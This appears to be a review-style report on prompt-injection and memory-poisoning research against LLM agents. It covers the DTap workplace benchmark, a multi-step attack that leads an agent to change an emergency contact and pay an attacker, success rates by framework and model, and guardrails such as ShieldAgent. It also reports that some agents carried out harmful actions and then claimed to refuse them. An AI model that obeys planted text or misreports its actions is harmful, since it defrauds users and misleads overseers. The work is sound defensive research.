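Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Planted text entered memory in 34.25% of cases on OpenClaw and 66.67% on Hermes. Once there, it influenced a later session 17.40% of the time on OpenClaw and 64.70% on Hermes. Combining the two rates for each type of attack gives an average of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

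Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the large gap must come mostly from the software around it. This is some of the best evidence for Li's argument that securing the model is not enough. Hermes is better at remembering but easier to poison because it saves information more readily and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw consults its memory only when the model decides to search it.

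The exact rates warrant caution because the team tested only one model and, in the email, Slack and web-browsing cases, gave the agent the planted text directly, labelled as untrusted, instead of having it fetch the text with a tool. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark released in November, uses a similar attacker who changes what an agent observes but not its instructions, the user's requests or the memory software.

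Dash and colleagues tested four existing guardrails against prompt injection. The best caught 84.44% of attacks with obvious signs, such as an explicit command, but only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experiences. A false statement about office network policy, for example, contains no suspicious command for a filter to detect. The team therefore recommends checking what an agent is about to store in memory and recording where each entry came from.

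### Checking memories before the agent uses them

In *ExpGuard*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) proposed checking memory entries later, when an agent retrieves them. (The lead author is Yuzhou Chen of Zhejiang University, not Zhaorun Chen of AgentPoison.) In their example, an agent has stored an unverified note saying that routine cleanup means clearing the whole workspace. A later request to remove only temporary files is harmless on its own, but an agent that follows the note deletes other files too.

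To learn which entries are dangerous, the team runs the same task twice from the same starting point, once with the original entry and once with its instructions neutralised. They label the original entry high-risk for attacks if an attack succeeds only with that entry, and high-risk for task failure if the legitimate task succeeds only with the neutralised version. A predictor trained on these labels examines each retrieved entry, along with its origin and the current task. A language model rewrites risky entries, and the predictor checks them again before the agent sees them.

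The paired runs provide the comparison that AgentPoison's question-answering score lacked, because an error in both runs does not count against the entry. They can also show that an entry is safe for one task and dangerous for another, which fits Li's view that risk depends on the application. The team reports that ExpGuard identifies risky entries and protects agents. Hidden triggers could still be hard for it to detect, since a poisoned entry may look harmless in every training run without the trigger.

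### Attacking a web agent through the page

An attacker can also target what the agent is currently reading instead of its memory. *AdvAgent* (2024), which Li's group presented at ICML in 2025, attacks web-browsing agents by hiding instructions in a page's HTML, where the agent reads them but a person viewing the page does not see them. The attacker needs no access to the agent's model. The team first had a language model write many candidate injections and recorded which ones worked on the agent. They then trained a second model on both the successes and the failures to write new injections. The design also lets an attacker change the intended action, for example from buying one product to buying another. The trained model could mislead web agents into taking actions the attacker chose, and the team credits its performance to learning from the agents' responses.

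## Agents attacked in simulated workplaces

AgentPoison and the attacks that followed it each targeted one part of an agent. In May 2026, Chen and colleagues released the DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap), the sandbox Li had announced in the 2025 talk. It tests whole agents while they do office work and lets the attacker plant text in several places at once.

The platform covers 14 domains, including finance, law, medicine, travel and coding, and imitates more than 50 services, such as Gmail, Slack, PayPal and Salesforce. Each imitation has its own database and gives the agent tools with the same names, descriptions and inputs as the real service. Testers can reset a service to any saved state, so they can run one attack on many agents from the same starting point.

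In an indirect attack, the user makes a legitimate request, but a third party has planted harmful instructions where the agent will find them. In a direct attack, the user is the attacker and may also plant text elsewhere. The benchmark has 6,682 tasks: 1,998 indirect attacks, 1,878 direct attacks and 2,806 ordinary tasks that measure whether the agent is useful.

An automated attacker called DTap-Red developed the attacks. It starts with a harmful goal that the team derived from a policy, a regulation or a known risk. Like ARMS, the group's automated attacker for image-to-text models, it draws on a memory of past attempts and a library of strategies, but it also has to decide where to plant the text. After the target agent runs, a script written for that task checks the simulated services, for example to see whether PayPal processed an unauthorised transaction. If the attack failed, another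 judge reads the record of the run and suggests a change, such as moving the text if the agent never opened the email containing it, or disguising the text better if the agent read and rejected it. DTap-Red had at most ten rounds per goal, and people then reviewed the results and chose which attacks to keep.

Checking the services instead of the agent's words mattered because agents built with two frameworks, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK, often carried out a harmful action and then said they would not do it. Chen and colleagues suspect that these frameworks send tool calls in batches, which leaves the model little chance to reason between calls. The scripts count an attack as successful only if it fully achieves its goal, so the success rates leave out partial harm.

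### An unauthorised payment

In one published case, the attacker plants three harmless-looking items. An email adds a task to the user's to-do list to update an emergency contact, and a Slack message adds another to pay that contact a deposit. A calendar note contains a request to work through the list. The agent finds the list in a document the user trusts and does the tasks in order, changing the emergency contact to the attacker and then sending the attacker the money.

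No single message contains a request to pay a stranger, so a filter that checks messages one at a time has little to detect. A guardrail that holds payments to unfamiliar accounts would be more likely to stop the attack. Chen and colleagues found that agents were generally worst at resisting harms that build up over several ordinary-looking steps, such as this one, and best at refusing to produce openly harmful content.

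### Success rates by agent

When the team simply asked agents to carry out the harmful goals, almost all of them refused. The optimised attacks did much better.

| Framework | Model | Indirect attacks | Direct attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
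| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |

Claude Code resisted direct attacks best, by two points, but OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 did clearly better against indirect attacks and also completed more of the ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues nevertheless call Claude Code the most robust agent against both kinds of attack. They also write that agents on every framework except Google's resisted indirect attacks better than direct ones by over 20%, but the widest gap in their results is 18 points, and Claude Code's is 1.7.

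Their remark that agents are harder to attack in financial settings also needs qualifying. In the finance domain, indirect attacks succeeded only 7.1% of the time against Claude Code, but 60.0% against the Google agent and 54.8% against OpenClaw with DeepSeek, each above that agent's average.

An agent that can't finish ordinary tasks often can't finish an attack either, so the low indirect rate for GPT-OSS-120B is probably not a sign of good security. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *LEANGUARD* when they ran seven of the platform's domains on small Qwen models. The smallest model completed 20.2% of ordinary tasks, and indirect attacks on it succeeded 3.1% of the time. A model about ten times larger from the same series completed 67.4% of ordinary tasks, and indirect attacks on it succeeded 37.0% of the time.

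### Framework or model

The comparison that bears most directly on Li's argument is between the two agents that ran GPT-5.2. Moving that model from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw cut the success rate of direct attacks from 58.8% to 38.6% and of indirect attacks from 46.7% to 35.6%, while the agent completed only two points fewer ordinary tasks. (Chen and colleagues describe this as a combined reduction of about 31%, which they get by adding the two drops in percentage points. Direct attacks actually became about a third less successful and indirect ones about a quarter.)

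This is good evidence that the software around a model affects security, but it doesn't support their claim that the framework plays the dominant role for most agents. GPT-5.2 is the only model they tried in two frameworks, and changing the model inside OpenClaw made at least as much difference as changing the framework. Replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 halved the success rate of indirect attacks, and replacing it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised the success rate of direct attacks by 21 points.

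The framework's benefit also varied with the type of work. For GPT-5.2, OpenClaw cut the success rate of indirect attacks in office workflows from 63.1% to 26.1% but made almost no difference in law, medicine or telecoms.

In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) replayed 98 of the platform's attacks on three other models in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. With MiniMax-M2.7, the attacks succeeded 53.1% of the time in Claude Code and 16.3% in Codex. With Kimi-K2.6, they succeeded more often in Codex (58.2%) than in Claude Code (36.7%). A framework that is safer with one model can evidently be more dangerous with another, so testing the model or the framework alone could mislead a buyer.

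### Where the attacker plants the text

An attacker on the platform can write in the user's prompt, a tool's description, the environment (emails, documents and web pages) or a skill (reusable instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job). Chen and colleagues conclude that agents trust tools and skills more than the environment, and that combining these channels makes an attack stronger.

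The first conclusion fits most of the results. On the Google agent, attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time through the environment, 63.4% through tool descriptions and 83.3% through skills. On Claude Code, attacks through tool descriptions also succeeded more often than those through the environment, at 31.4% compared with 19.7%, while skills fell in between at 27.8%. This may be because a framework presents a tool description to the model as part of its own set-up and an email as outside material.

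The evidence that combining attack methods makes them more effective is mixed. On Claude Code, skill and tool injections together succeeded 43.6% of the time, more than either did alone. On the Google agent, the same combination succeeded 64.1% of the time, well below the rate for skill injections alone. With DeepSeek in OpenClaw, tool injections succeeded 63.8% of the time alone, but only 39.6% when the attacker also used the environment.

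These comparisons are weak evidence either way because each channel has its own set of tasks. Harder goals may need combined attacks, which would make combining look useless even if it helps. The skill results probably also rest on very few cases. The published rates for skills alone (83.3%, 77.8%, 27.8% and 16.7%) all match multiples of 1/18, so the team may have had as few as 18 such tasks. With 18 tasks, the Google agent's 83.3% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 95%. A better test would attack the same goals through each channel separately and then through both.

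Chen and colleagues also credit OpenClaw with stronger safeguards against malicious tools, since tool injections succeeded against it only 21.1% of the time with GPT-5.5. But the rate was 42.9% with GPT-5.2 and 63.8% with DeepSeek, the latter slightly above the Google agent's, so the low rate seems to be due mostly to the model.

### What replaying attacks leaves out

The benchmark includes only attacks that had succeeded against a surrogate agent running GPT-5.1 on OpenAI's framework. The team then replayed these attacks unchanged on the other agents. This gives every agent the same test, but it excludes goals that the attacker never achieved against the surrogate, so the reported success rates overstate how often an arbitrary attack would work.

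Tuning attacks on a surrogate may also penalise agents that resemble it, as in the group's image tests. In the GPT-5.2 comparison, one agent shared the surrogate's framework and OpenClaw did not, so some of OpenClaw's apparent advantage could come from facing attacks that DTap-Red had tuned to a different framework. Resemblance can't explain all the results, though, because indirect attacks succeeded most often against the Google agent.

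The benchmark probably understates the danger from real attackers, who would adapt to the agent they were attacking. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RATION*, using a guardrail they had built that limits an agent to actions that fit the user's request and to normal levels of activity. In the telecoms domain, replayed attacks succeeded against the guarded agent 6.4% of the time. An automated search that had information about the guardrail and adjusted its attacks after each attempt succeeded 15.7% of the time. Most of the successful adaptive attacks used tool descriptions, which the guardrail treated as trusted. When the team restored the original descriptions before each run, the adaptive success rate fell to 1.2%.

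Du and colleagues also reran the platform's indirect attacks on an unguarded GPT-5.4 agent and got 38.7%, close to the original 40.0%. The results differed more in individual domains. In telecoms, they measured 42.3% where Chen and colleagues had reported 20.8%, perhaps because the two teams set up their agents differently. Chen and colleagues have published the full record of the runs and the judges' verdicts, so anyone can look into such differences.

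Mao and colleagues also wrote new attacks for their 98 cases, using what their system had learned about each agent's weaknesses. With one attempt per case, the new attacks did slightly worse on average than the published ones. This is consistent with Li's remark that extra attack algorithms added little, but a single attempt without feedback is a poor test of what a persistent attacker could do.

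### Newer models

All the models in the original evaluation now have successors. Figures for the newer models come mainly from a different test of indirect prompt injection, which Schneier on Security reported in July 2026 in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Given 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5.

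On DTap, a single replayed attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 17.7% of the time, almost as often as 15 attempts did on the other test. DTap's attacks therefore look considerably harder to resist, and they would probably succeed against Opus 5 more than 2.0% of the time. Still, the tenfold difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 on the other test counts against the view that the model is only a small part of an agent's security. A customer would gain more security by choosing Opus 5 over GPT-5.5 than by changing the framework around GPT-5.2.

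### When people do the attacking

In March and April 2025, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a public competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models. The agents worked under set rules in 44 simulated settings. In one, the agent acted as a medical clerk and was not allowed to open other patients' records. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts. More than 62,000 of these got an agent to break its rules, and every model failed at least once on each targeted behaviour.

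In the competition, indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. On DTap, seven of the eight agents were more vulnerable to direct attacks than to indirect ones. These results probably don't conflict. The competition counted every session, including the failed ideas people tried while talking to an agent, whereas DTap counts only attacks that had already worked on another agent. A direct attacker on DTap can also tamper with tools and documents. Neither project therefore shows whether companies should worry more about their users or about outsiders.

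The competition gives better evidence of how repeated attempts affect success. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. Models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of behaviours when each was attempted once, and most models were close to 100% with ten attempts. DTap's rates come from one attack per task and fall in a similar range to those for single attempts, so repeated attempts would presumably succeed much more often there too.

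Zou and colleagues also found that attacks that succeeded against more robust models transferred best to other models. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou put the overall transfer rate at 15% to 50%, depending on the model. If the same pattern holds on DTap, developing the attacks on a more robust surrogate than GPT-5.1 could have raised their success rates against every agent.

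### ShieldAgent

Li's group had built a guardrail for agents before it built the platform. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes a second agent that checks each of the first agent's actions against written policies, such as laws or company handbooks. GPT-4o extracts individual rules from the policies, rewrites vague ones as conditions that are either true or false, and merges duplicates. The system then groups the rules by the action they govern.

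When the protected agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent fetches the rules for that action, establishes the relevant facts from the current page and the history, and runs code to check each rule. It then compares two versions of the situation, one in which the agent acts and one in which it doesn't. Every rule has a weight. If S is the total weight of the rules that a version satisfies, the probability of that version is proportional to e^S. ShieldAgent allows the action if

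P(act) − P(don't act) ≥ ε,

where ε is a threshold that the operator sets.

Suppose the only rule is that the agent needs the user's confirmation to pay a new account. The rule's weight is 2 and ε is zero. The account is new and the user has not confirmed. Paying breaks the rule, so S is 0 and e^S is 1. Not paying satisfies it, so S is 2 and e^S is about 7.4. The probabilities are 0.12 for paying and 0.88 for not paying. The difference is −0.76, so ShieldAgent blocks the payment. If the user has confirmed, paying and not paying both satisfy the rule, so the difference is zero and ShieldAgent allows the payment. Training adjusts the weights so that inaccurate rules count for less.

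ShieldAgent's calculation is reliable only if the facts that go into it are correct. In the emergency-contact case, it would block the payment if it recognised that the user had never approved the new contact, but would allow the payment if it mistook the planted to-do item for the user's approval.

Chen, Kang and Li tested ShieldAgent on about 3,000 recorded runs of a web agent in six simulated web environments. They produced the unsafe runs with AgentPoison and with AdvWeb, an early version of the group's AdvAgent attack. ShieldAgent correctly classified 90.4% of the AgentPoison cases and 91.7% of the AdvWeb ones, and wrongly flagged 5.6% and 4.0% of safe runs. The abstract reports an 11.3% average improvement over earlier methods, which is a relative gain over a system that checks every rule in turn. The best earlier guardrail on average was GuardAgent, which Li also co-wrote, and ShieldAgent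 beat it by about eight percentage points.

Judging recorded runs is easier than making a working agent follow policy. When the team connected ShieldAgent to a live web agent, the average share of completed tasks that followed policy rose from 45% to 64% across the six environments. On GitLab it rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so about half of the completed tasks there still broke a rule. The team reported compliance only for completed tasks, so it is unclear how many tasks the agent failed because of the guardrail. ShieldAgent was also slow, taking over 30 seconds per recorded run, about five times as long as asking GPT-4o directly for a verdict.

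ShieldAgent does not appear to have been tested on DTap in any published work. The platform paper cites it only as earlier work, although the released software lets developers run their own code before and after every tool call, which is where such a guardrail would run. Du and colleagues tested 13 existing defences against the platform's indirect attacks, but not ShieldAgent. One of the 13 was Twin Agent, a 2026 system co-written by Li that keeps untrusted text away from the part of the agent that can act. It cut the attack success rate from 38.7% to 20.5%, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 80.7% to 62.5%. Du and colleagues' own guardrail cut the attack success rate to 16.5% with almost no loss of usefulness.

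The closest thing to a test of ShieldAgent's approach is Sankar and colleagues' LeanGuard, which also checks each tool call against formal rules. Across five Qwen models, it reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the team had allowed the agents to read records but not to change anything. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, task completion held at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The telecoms result is impressive, but those agents mostly looked things up, so it doesn't test the harder task of allowing genuine payments while blocking fraudulent ones.
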